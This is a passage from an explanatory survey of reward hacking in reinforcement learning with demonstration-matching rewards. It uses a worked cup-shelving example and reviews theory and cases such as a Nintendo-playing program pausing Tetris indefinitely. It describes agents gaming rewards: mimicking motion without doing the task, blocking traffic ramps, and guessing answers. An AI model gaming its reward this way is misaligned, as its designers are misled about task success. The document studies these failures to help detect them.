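# Gaming rewards defined by similarity to demonstrations

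## How an agent is rewarded for resembling a demonstration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, might control a robot arm. At each step it receives a description of its surroundings (the state) and chooses an action. The rule that turns states into actions is its policy. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which is its only information about what its designers want. Training changes the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1.

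Someone therefore has to supply the reward. They can write a formula over measured quantities, such as the distance between a cup and the shelf it belongs on. This is a hand-written reward. They can also record somebody doing the task and reward the agent for behaving like the recording. The recording, or demonstration, may consist of states, actions, poses or just video. A reward that comes from this resemblance, or from a model trained on such recordings, is a demonstration-matching reward. However, an agent can resemble the recording without completing the task. When it earns a high reward that way, it is gaming the reward, which researchers also call reward hacking.

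People accept this risk because rewards are often hard to write by hand. Sometimes the outcome is hard to measure. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of lifting an object, where the obvious reward is the object's height. A simulator provides that height, but a robot with a camera has to estimate it. In other cases nobody knows what formula to write. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted animated characters to move naturally, but rules of thumb such as symmetry or low effort do not fit every kind of movement. In *PhysHOI*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted a simulated body to learn basketball, where dribbling, passing and spinning the ball on a fingertip would each need a separate reward. And if an agent is rewarded only for completing the task, it may never receive a reward, because an untrained agent rarely completes anything by luck.

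There are four common ways to turn resemblance into a number, and one example can illustrate them all. In the demonstration, a person steers a robot arm to a cup, closes the gripper on it, carries it to a shelf and lets go. The agent later makes two attempts. In one, it puts the cup on the shelf by a slightly different path. In the other, the gripper closes on nothing just above the rim, and the arm then repeats the demonstrated movement almost perfectly while the cup stays on the table. All the numbers in this example are invented.

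### Distance to a reference motion

A tracking reward compares the agent's pose at each moment with the pose that a recorded motion, the reference motion, prescribes for that moment. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use a typical version to get humanoid robots to reproduce human movements such as cartwheels:

r = exp(−e² / σ²)

Here e is the error and σ is the error the designers treat as normal. A perfect match gives 1, an error of σ gives 0.37, and an error of 2σ gives 0.02. Liao and colleagues add up four such terms, for position, orientation, speed and rotation speed, each averaged over a set of body parts.

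Suppose σ is 5 cm and the reward covers only the position of the arm. The attempt that shelves the cup deviates from the reference by 3 cm on average and earns about 0.70 per step, while the attempt with an empty gripper deviates by 1 cm and earns 0.96. More training on this reward will not help, because the formula does not include the cup.

In *One-Shot High-Fidelity Imitation*, Paine, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks by rewarding it for matching a demonstration. They noted that a reward based on the arm's joint readings may not encourage it to touch the blocks, because those readings contain no information about objects. They therefore added a second term that compares camera images pixel by pixel. The images show the blocks but don't give the exact position of the blocks or the arm. Combining the two terms worked best.

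Something similar to the empty gripper example appears in the results of Wang and colleagues. Of the three methods they measured on five grasping sequences, their adaptation of DeepMimic, an earlier tracking method, kept the simulated body closest to the recording, with an average error of 44.7 mm, but only 27.0% of its frames counted as successful. Their own reward, which also scores whether the right things are touching, let the body drift further, to an average error of 71.1 mm, but 95.4% of frames were successful. This case is messier than the invented one because a frame counted as successful only if the body, the object and the contacts were all correct. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the DeepMimic version received an object term or learned human motion only.

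### Similarity of embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers into which a neural network turns an image, video or text, so that similar items end up close together. To get a reward, one embeds the demonstration as z_d and a video of the agent as z_v, and compares the two lists. The scalar product, z_d · z_v, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides that sum by the lengths of both lists:

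r = (z_d · z_v) / (‖z_d‖ ‖z_v‖)

Sontakke and colleagues use the plain scalar product and pay it out once, at the end of each attempt.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three will do here. Let the demonstration be (3, 4, 1), where the first two entries happen to reflect the arm and the room and the third reflects the cup. A successful video with the same embedding has a scalar product of 26 and a cosine of 1. The empty gripper gives (3, 4, −1), which scores 24, or a cosine of 0.92. The cup does count, then, but for little, and a change of lighting could easily outweigh it. The choice between the two formulas matters as well. If some feature of the empty-gripper video doubled its embedding to (6, 8, −2), the cosine would stay at 0.92 and the scalar product would rise to 48, well above the score of the demonstration itself. (Many networks scale all embeddings to the same length,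 and then the two formulas agree.)

A reward of this type depends on everything in the picture, to the extent that the network learned to register it in earlier training. It can't reflect what the camera misses, such as a cup hidden behind the gripper or the force of the grip. It can also miss short events. Sontakke and colleagues keep only 32 of 128 frames before embedding them, so a slip that lasts one or two frames may be left out.

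### The output of a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method that needs no fixed measure of distance. A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s) is the probability, by its own estimate, that the moment s comes from a demonstration. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turn it into a reward like this:

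r = −log(1 − D(s))

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.11 when D = 0.1, 0.69 when D = 0.5 and 2.30 when D = 0.9. In each round of training, the agent acts, the discriminator updates on the new behaviour, and the agent then updates to earn more reward from the new discriminator. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the agent as learning to fool the discriminator.

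The discriminator keeps learning, so its scoring changes during training. A trick that earns a high reward now becomes an example of agent behaviour in the next update, which should lower its reward. This is an advantage over a fixed formula, but it only works if the trick shows up in the discriminator's input, which designers choose. For humanoids, that input often describes only the body. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), for instance, uses a short history of poses and velocities. With such input, the discriminator cannot distinguish the empty gripper from the demonstrator. The empty gripper gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, while the attempt that shelves the cup by a different path gets perhaps D = 0.4 and a reward of 0.51.

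Camera images would show that the gripper is empty, but they would also include details irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues varied the colour of the gripper between demonstrator and agent. If the demonstrator's gripper is dark and the agent's is light, colour alone is enough to tell them apart, and D might be 0.02 for both attempts. The reward is then 0.02 whether or not the cup reaches the shelf. Żołna and colleagues argue that the problem grows as the agent improves, because its behaviour becomes more like the demonstrator's and only the irrelevant differences remain. This error is the opposite of gaming, since the agent can complete the task and still be denied the reward.

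### The estimate of a progress model

A progress model learns from videos of a task to estimate how far the task has advanced, or whether it is complete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey the ways to train one. A common shortcut is to assume that later frames of a successful video show more progress, so that frame t of T gets the label t/T and nobody has to annotate anything. The reward can be the estimate p itself or its change from one step to the next:

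r_t = p(o_t) − p(o_{t−1})

where o_t is what the model receives at step t, which may be a single image or the video so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final estimate minus the starting one.

In every demonstration, the arm reaches the shelf near the end, so a progress model might score the successful attempt at 0.97 and the one with an empty gripper at 0.85. The survey lists weak spots that fit this example rather well: slight object motion, unstable grasps, early contact failure, and moments that look alike but follow different histories. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that an estimate may stay high after a wrong move, as it might if the arm dropped the cup halfway and carried on. *RARM* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It locates the agent along a single demonstration and rewards only forward progress that the model is confident about.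 It avoids using raw similarity as a reward to reduce false positives, which are high rewards for behaviour that fails the task.

### What counts as gaming

Detecting gaming requires measuring both the reward used in training and task success, which somebody has to judge without relying on that reward, for example by checking whether the cup is on the shelf. An agent games its reward when the reward is high but the task is not done. The natural standard for a high reward is what a successful attempt earns. Gaming does not imply intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. It also recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

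*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example of what such a log can reveal. A general-purpose model trained on images and text used a written instruction and a generic prompt to judge whether a robot had finished assembling a nut. The predicted reward climbed during training, so the run would have looked successful from the reward curve alone, but the robot never completed the task.

Several other things can go wrong, and not all of them are gaming. Here are some invented attempts at the cup task under the tracking reward from before, with σ at 5 cm:

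| What happens | Average error | Reward per step | Cup on shelf? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper misses the cup and the arm copies the movement | 1 cm | 0.96 | No | Gaming |
| The arm wanders off and stalls | 10 cm | 0.02 | No | Plain failure |
| The arm carries the cup the long way round | 8 cm | 0.08 | Yes | Success in an odd style |
| The demonstrator's gripper missed the cup, and the arm copies that | 1 cm | 0.96 | No | Faithful copy of a bad demonstration |

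Plain failure can look like gaming on video. In *DONIC*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of simulated robot hands to reproduce recorded handling of objects. In the sequences they illustrate, one rival method moves its hands while the object hardly moves, which resembles the empty gripper example. But the rival's wrists were also about 20 cm off target on average, so it probably wasn't receiving much reward for its hand movements either.

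Whether odd behavior is a matter of style or a failure depends on how the task is defined. When Wang and colleagues trained a simulated player without their contact term, it used its head to help control the ball in a toss-and-catch exercise. That could count as success if the task were only to keep the ball under control. But the researchers wanted the player to reproduce the recorded skill, and their measure of success requires the right contacts.

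The first and last rows of the table have the same two measurements, so distinguishing them requires checking the demonstration as well. If the demonstration also fails the task, the reward worked as intended and the fault is in the data. Milder versions of this are common. Paine and colleagues set out to copy demonstrations closely even where some actions are accidental or irrelevant, and Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, note that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform its demonstrator.

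The measure of success can also depend on resemblance to the demonstration. Sun and colleagues count a sequence as successful only if, among other criteria, the average of the hand's and the object's position errors is at most 10 cm. If the hand is 2 cm off, the object can be 18 cm off its path and the sequence still meets this criterion. An accurate hand can thus make up for a misplaced object, which makes the measure less useful for detecting gaming.

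### The hand-made part of a matching reward

All these rewards take their targets from data, but people still design them, as they do hand-written rewards. Liao and colleagues set σ by experiment, pick which body parts count, weight three penalties and choose how far the robot may stray before an attempt ends. That stopping rule is effectively part of the reward, because the tracking terms are always positive and an early end loses the reward from the remaining steps. Żołna and colleagues restart an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for ten steps in a row. With embeddings, designers choose the network, the camera position and the cropping.

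Researchers introduced discriminators partly to reduce this work. Ho and Ermon point out that older methods matched the demonstrator on a short list of hand-picked features, and could fail when the list did not capture what the expert was doing. Peng and colleagues similarly object that people often design the error measures in tracking rewards by hand and struggle to tune them across many skills. Yet their discriminator covers only the style of movement, and a separate hand-written reward specifies where the character should walk or what it should punch. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also adds a discriminator's style reward to a task reward, so in both cases only part of the reward depends on similarity to demonstrations.

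The contrast is therefore one of degree, and for the cup it matters less than what the reward measures. If a hand-written reward equals minus the cup's distance from the shelf, moving the empty gripper doesn't raise it, because its author chose to measure the cup. Had the author used the gripper's distance from the shelf, the trick would work as well as it does on the tracking reward. A tracking reward can also include the cup's recorded path. With σ at 5 cm, the cup term is practically zero if the cup ends up 60 cm from its recorded position. The empty gripper still gets its 0.96 out of a possible 2 if the designers add the cup term to the arm term, but it gets almost nothing if they multiply the two. Wang and colleagues multiply their terms so that a high reward requires every part to match well. Sun and colleagues use a weighted sum, in which good hand tracking still adds to the reward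 even when the object doesn't move.

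## What theory says about when matching implies success

A matching reward compares only the aspects of behavior its designers chose to include, and the agent rarely matches the demonstrations perfectly. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives conditions under which a good match still implies good performance. Several ways of gaming a matching reward work by breaking one of those conditions.

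### Matching the right features

Abbeel and Ng describe each state s with a list of features, φ(s), each between 0 and 1. For driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. They assume that the true reward, meaning what the designers want, is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Nobody needs to know the weights w, but their absolute values must add up to no more than 1.

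Let μ be the list of average feature values while the agent acts, and μ_E the same list for the demonstrator. (Abbeel and Ng use discounted totals, which differ from a weighted average only by a constant factor.) Because the reward is a weighted sum, the agent's average reward is w · μ and the demonstrator's is w · μ_E. The gap between them is

|w · μ − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖

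The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The length of w is at most 1, so an agent whose features are within ε of the demonstrator's loses at most ε in average reward.

This guarantee holds for every permitted choice of weights, so the designers don't have to know how the demonstrator trades speed against safety. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. The guarantee holds even though the final weights may be quite different from the true ones.

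Here is the cup task again, with three features and invented averages. The true reward counts only the third feature, so w = (0, 0, 1).

| | Gripper near shelf | Gripper closed | Cup on shelf | Mismatch, all features | Mismatch without the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent shelves the cup by another path | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Agent moves an empty gripper | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

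With all three features, the successful agent loses 0.02 in true reward, which is within its limit of 0.041. The empty gripper loses 0.20, exactly its limit. If the designers leave out the cup feature, the empty gripper matches the demonstrations perfectly, and better than the successful agent does, even though it never succeeds. The theorem still holds, but it now covers only rewards made from the two remaining features, and the true reward isn't one of them.

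Abbeel and Ng allow for a true reward that is only roughly a weighted sum of the features, in which case the agent may lose an additional amount proportional to the largest error in that approximation. In the cup task, the arm can have the same pose in two states, one with the cup on the shelf and one with the cup still on the table. The true rewards are 1 and 0, but the two remaining features are identical, so any weighted sum is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the states. The additional loss in average reward can be twice the largest error, which is at least 1 here. Since 1 is the whole range of the reward, the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible loss.

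If every state-action pair is its own feature, there is no need to choose features. The list μ then records how often the agent visits each pair, and an exact match guarantees the same average for any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Ho and Ermon's discriminator method aims for this kind of match, but it still requires a state description that includes the cup.

### Order

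In some tasks, the reward depends on what happened earlier. A robot that assembles parts in the wrong order may pass through all the right states without producing anything that works. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, point out that no weighted sum of single-frame features can express such a reward, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not apply even if every frame shows every relevant object.

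Rewards based on optimal transport have exactly this weakness. Optimal transport is a method for pairing two sets of items at the lowest total cost. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, describe the usual version for video. The cost c(i, j) of pairing the agent's frame i with the demonstration's frame j is 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings. If both videos have T frames, each frame has a weight of 1/T to distribute over its partners. The computer finds the cheapest set of pairing weights m(i, j), and the agent's reward for frame i is

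r_i = −Σ_j c(i, j) m(i, j)

Suppose the demonstration shows a drawer opening in three frames: closed, half open, open. The agent starts with an open drawer and closes it. With invented costs:

| Agent's frame | Cost against closed | Cost against half open | Cost against open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (open) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 (half open) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 (closed) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The pairing with the lowest total distance matches open with open, half open with half open and closed with closed. That total is 0, so the reward is the highest possible. Comparing the frames in order, 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, would give an average distance of (0.8 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.53 and reveal the mistake.

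The problem remains even if the drawer starts out closed, as it normally would in training and does in the demonstration. Fu and colleagues consider a demonstration that spends two frames in one state and then moves to a second. An agent that moves to the second state early and then goes back produces the same three frames in a different order. It could therefore open the drawer, push it shut again and receive full reward even though the drawer ends up closed.

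Dynamic time warping restores order by aligning two sequences so that the pairs never run backwards in time. Huey and colleagues show that this solves the reversal problem but lets any number of the agent's frames pair with the same moment of the demonstration. They construct a case in which an agent stuck at an intermediate stage earns as much as one that finishes. Fu and colleagues instead allow a frame to pair only with frames at roughly the same time in the demonstration, which assumes that agent and demonstrator move at similar speeds. Huey and colleagues show that if they don't, a slow agent that never reaches the later stages can outscore one that completes them all.

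Their own reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the agent has already gone through the earlier frames in order and now matches the last one. If P(t, j) is the probability that the agent's frame t matches demonstration frame j, the running score is

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j)}

and the reward at time t is the score for the second-to-last frame times the match with the last one. For the drawer, let P be 1 for identical frames, 0.1 for neighbouring stages and 0.01 for closed against open. Opening the drawer then earns 0.001, 0.1 and 1 over the three frames, while closing it earns 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001. Both groups report that agents trained with their order-aware rewards perform better. Huey and colleagues also found that ORCA can get stuck when an agent covers most stages quickly and neglects a few vital ones, so they first train on a reward that assumes similar timing.

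### Whether the demonstration caps the reward

One reason to expect matching rewards to be safer is that a demonstration seems to limit how much reward an agent can earn. An agent rewarded for points in a game may find a way to keep collecting them forever, but nothing can resemble a recording more closely than an exact copy.

Whether this is true depends on the formula. Let the demonstration have the two-dimensional embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5:

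| Embedding of the agent's behaviour | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine | Scalar product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), an exact copy | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| (4, 3) | 1.4 | 0.96 | 24 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| (0, 10) | 6.7 | 0.8 | 40 |

A reward that falls with distance is highest at distance 0, and a cosine can't exceed 1. The scalar product has no upper limit, as the doubled embedding of the empty gripper suggested. Any embedding less than 90 degrees away from the demonstration will score higher than an exact copy if it is long enough. The embedding in the last row points in a clearly different direction and still scores 40.

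Where the ceiling exists, other behaviour can reach it too. Under the cosine, every positive multiple of (3, 4), such as (6, 8), ties with the exact copy. Under a distance, only the point (3, 4) gets the top score, but two different behaviours may have the same embedding or the same arm poses. This is how the empty gripper gets its high score, and gaming requires only a tie. The ceiling can even make gaming harder to notice. A scalar product of 40 should raise suspicion when the demonstration itself scores 25, whereas a cosine of 1 looks like success.

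The ceiling limits the reward for each comparison, not the total return, so an agent that earns up to 1 per step can collect twice as much as an exact copy of the demonstrator if it makes an attempt last 200 steps instead of 100. When the reward comes from a discriminator, its sign can also favour long or short attempts. Hand-written rewards often have ceilings too. For example, a reward equal to minus the cup's distance from the shelf is never above 0.

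### How rarely an imperfect reward is unhackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train on any imperfect reward, whether written by people or learned by a computer. They call the reward used in training a proxy. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

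"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that a proxy reward is almost never unhackable, meaning that increasing the expected proxy reward never decreases the expected true reward. Across all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

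The cup task shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose there are three policies, with these invented results:

- A always shelves the cup, with a matching reward of 1 and a success rate of 100%.
- B always moves an empty gripper, with a matching reward of 0.9 and a success rate of 0%.
- C always stalls, with a matching reward of 0 and a success rate of 0%.

No two of these are in conflict, since A is best on both counts and B merely beats C in a tie. Now add an agent that behaves like A in half of its attempts and like C in the other half. It earns 0.5 and succeeds half the time. B earns 0.9 and never succeeds, so training would favour the change from a half-competent agent to a useless one. If B earned only 0.1, an agent that succeeded in 5% of its attempts would run into the same problem. The conflict disappears only when B earns exactly what C earns, in other words when there is no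 partial credit for moving the arm correctly. (This shortcut lets the agent pick a policy at random before each attempt. Skalse and colleagues also prove the harder case, in which its choices depend only on the current state.)

A reward that measures resemblance to a demonstration gives partial credit almost by definition, and it scores two successful attempts differently if one looks less like the demonstration. Nearly all demonstration-matching rewards are therefore hackable in this sense. Most hand-written rewards are too, including the cup's distance from the shelf, which gives partial credit for bringing the cup near the shelf, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either kind.

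Among a finite set of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner, and that either cleans a room or doesn't. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Omissions are safe here as long as everything omitted is together worth no more than any single thing included. The cup task didn't meet this condition, because its reward omitted the only thing that mattered.

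Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that people should check the resulting policy before deploying it. They list imitation learning as a possible alternative to optimising rewards, but an agent that imitates by maximising a matching reward is still optimising a reward. They also caution that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice, because the definition counts conflicts between policies that training would never find. Their proofs cover only rewards that depend on the current state and action, so they don't apply to a score for a whole video unless the state includes the history.

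### Hacking relative to a base policy

If nearly every reward is hackable, calling a reward hackable doesn't help much to tell good rewards from bad ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest a less strict definition that starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and also describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

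For the cup task, the base policy might be a mediocre agent that shelves the cup in 60% of its attempts. If training turns it into an agent that always moves an empty gripper, success falls to 0%, which counts as hacking under this definition. But if the base policy is an untrained agent that never succeeds, success can't fall. Its true reward is also constant, so the correlation is undefined. An agent can therefore game a matching reward in the ordinary sense without meeting the definition.

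Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much true reward an agent can lose. Write J for the average reward of a policy, R for the true reward, Q for the proxy, b for the base policy, ρ for the correlation, and σ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. For any policy π that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

[J(π, R) − J(b, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) · {[J(π, Q) − J(b, Q)] / σ_Q − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)}

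The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It grows quickly when the agent often does what the base policy rarely did.

Suppose the mediocre base policy shelves the cup in 60% of attempts with a matching reward of 0.7, stalls in 39% with a reward of 0.2, and moves an empty gripper in 1% with a reward of 0.96. Treating each attempt as a single step, the correlation between reward and success is 0.95. If training then produces an agent that only moves an empty gripper, its matching reward rises by 1.83 standard deviations. Because the base policy did this in only 1% of attempts, χ² is 99 and the theorem's square-root term is 3.02. The theorem therefore allows true reward to fall by up to 1.25 standard deviations. The actual fall, from 60% success to 0%, is 1.22 standard deviations. The high correlation offers almost no protection because it comes from behaviour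 that the trained agent no longer shows.

The remedy that follows from the theorem is to subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the penalty with a discriminator, much as Ho and Ermon do for imitation. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and agents trained on it blocked motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The true reward, based on commuting time, was about −2,300 for the base policy, −57,400 after training on the proxy alone, and −1,150 with the best penalty of this kind. None of the proxies in their five test environments measured similarity to a demonstration, so their results support using similarity to restrain another reward, not using it as the whole reward.

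### Success without matching

Matching the demonstrations can also be more than the task requires. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that have many correct answers, such as mathematics problems whose solutions can be written in different ways. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and must then answer new questions correctly. It gets no reward or other feedback on its own answers.

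Joshi and colleagues assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known, finite list of candidates, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The demonstrator could pick a style arbitrarily for each question, in which case no amount of data would reveal what it would write next. A learner then can't match the demonstrator's distribution of answers, but it can still answer nearly as well as the demonstrator.

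In a small example from the paper, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both rules. A standard method, maximum likelihood, picks a policy that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. That policy copies the demonstrator on training questions but may answer 1 on a new question, because the looser rule allows it. Answering 1 is wrong if the stricter rule is the true one, while answering 0 is correct under either rule.

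Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that generalises this idea. Each candidate rule starts with the same weight, and the learner gives the answer backed by the most total weight. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it discards the rules that would reject that answer and doubles the weight of any remaining rule that would have rejected the learner's answer. The total weight never rises, but each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which limits the number of mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten, provided the demonstrator is always correct.

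For the cup, this suggests working out what all the demonstrations have in common instead of copying each one. If the demonstrator puts cups on different parts of the shelf, an agent shouldn't lose reward for picking any other free spot. But the proof treats each answer as a single action, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts over hundreds of steps and learns by trial and error. It also requires someone to supply a list of candidate rules that includes the right one.

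### Imitators less able than the demonstrator

In the cases so far, an exact copy has always been possible, at least in principle. Often it isn't, as when a robot has to track a reference motion that is physically impossible for it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, that the closest available match can then be the worst option.

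His example is a person who stacks blocks. In 95% of attempts the person succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly but successfully, which the person never does. By many natural measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

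The discriminator reward from the cup task, −log(1 − D), illustrates this. Suppose a perfectly trained discriminator sees equal numbers of human and robot attempts. Slow stacking gets D = 0 and a reward of 0, because only the robot does it. If the robot's pile collapses in 5% of attempts, as the person's does, a collapse gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The robot therefore learns to fail more often. Once it fails every time, D for a collapse falls to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048, and the reward falls to 0.049. The robot keeps failing because this is still more than the 0 it would get for stacking the blocks.

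This result depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure is only the overlap between the two distributions of outcomes, a robot that fails in 5% of attempts and stacks slowly in the rest scores the same as one that always fails. A reward like ORCA, which checks the order of events without requiring the demonstrator's timing, could give slow stacking full credit. The argument is strongest against rewards that give no credit to behavior detectably different from the demonstrations, as a very good discriminator does.

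Christiano also offers the best general reply. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, he suggests that the demonstrator should adapt to the imitator. He imagines a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star that the agent can't learn to collect. The classifier learns that whoever collects a star is human, so the agent may end up chasing stars and scoring few points, even though it could have scored as many as the person. To prevent this, the person finds out which behavior identifies them as human and stops doing it. They play for the highest score they can get without collecting stars, and the classifier is retrained on the new recordings. In the block example, the person would stack more slowly.

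This can be difficult when people and machines do a task in very different ways, because a person may struggle to move as the machine would. Christiano suggests that software could help, for instance by letting the person tell an AI-controlled character where to go. He also thinks researchers already do something similar without planning to, by choosing tasks their systems can manage and demonstrations their systems can copy. In the original essay, he mentions the alternative of maximising a measure of the outcome or a person's rating of the behaviour. The agent would then stack the blocks whatever its speed, but it would again be maximising a proxy.

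## Case reports from games, text and driving

A hackable reward may never be hacked in practice, so this section examines three documented cases in which people used scores derived from human examples. The cases involve Nintendo games, text written by a language model, and self-driving cars. Only the language model learned by reinforcement learning. The game program searched for good moves without learning a policy, and the driving researchers used their scores to compare planners, not to train them.

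### Pausing Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System after a person has played each one briefly. The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep values such as the score, the level and the character's position at fixed addresses in it. Murphy recorded the memory while he played and had the program search for values that tended to rise.

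A single byte often isn't enough to measure progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, level 1-4 leads to level 2-1, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 even though the player has advanced. Murphy therefore compares lists of bytes lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words, so the second byte matters only if the first is tied. With the world first and the level second, (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4).

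The program builds such lists without knowing what any byte means. It starts with an empty list and adds bytes to the end, choosing at random among those that qualify. To qualify, a byte must never fall between two successive frames that tie on everything already in the list, and it must rise at least once between such frames. Here is an invented recording:

| Frame | Byte A | Byte B | Byte C |
|---|---|---|---|
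| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Only A can go first, because B and C both fall at some point. A has the same value in frames 1 and 2, and again in frames 3 and 4. B rises within both pairs, so it goes second. C falls from 7 to 5 within the first pair, so it is left out.

Real play includes setbacks, as when Mario steps back to get around an obstacle. The program therefore builds many orderings, some from the whole recording, some from each tenth of it, and some from widely spaced frames. It weights each ordering by how much higher the game state ranks on it at the end of the recording than at the start. A second program plays the game in an emulator, where it can save and restore the state. It tries 40 continuations, assembled initially from snippets of Murphy's button presses, and commits to the ten frames with the largest predicted weighted gains.

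Murphy derived this objective from a demonstration, but it does not measure similarity to that demonstration. The program can score higher than he did by raising the same numbers further, and in *Bubble Bobble* it completed more levels than he had. *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games* (Yirka, 2013) contrasted the method with earlier programs that mimic human players. Of the rewards described so far, it most resembles the progress model, which also treats later moments of a recording as signs of progress.

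In Tetris, the program stacked pieces badly and cleared no lines. Murphy suspects that it dropped the pieces quickly because each placed piece earns a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed. Murphy could see this simply by watching the recorded game.

Murphy doesn't explain the Tetris pause separately, but he offers a reason for a similar one in *Bubble Bobble*. Some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep rising while the game is paused, which probably counts as modest progress. The orderings learned for Tetris also seem to include frame counters. The program could pause because Murphy had pressed Start in the demonstration to get through the menus. In *Bubble Bobble* the pause was useful, because the program waited about a thousand frames until its search found a good continuation, then resumed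 and killed three monsters. The search found no such continuation in Tetris.

It isn't clear that the paused game earned a high reward compared with a successful attempt, because the counters also rise during good play, which adds points, and Murphy gives no scores for comparison. The case does show that the objective scored a frozen game higher than a lost one. During development, Murphy met a purer version of the problem, in which every continuation the search considered was to press nothing. He responded by capping how often the search could favour any one snippet.

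A faulty objective can also look like a weak search. Murphy spent about six weekends on a spot in *Super Mario Bros.* where Mario collected some coins and then kept jumping against a wall. While writing the paper, he found a bug that gave too much weight to orderings that started high. After he fixed it, Mario took the coins, jumped down and finished the level.

### Critiques that resemble human ones

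Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to compare two answers to a question, write a critique and name the better answer. The obvious reward is 1 for naming the right answer, but a model can get that by guessing. Even when strong models chose correctly, their critiques were often flawed, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The measure of a flawed critique was its lack of similarity to a human one, so an unusual but sound critique may count as flawed.)

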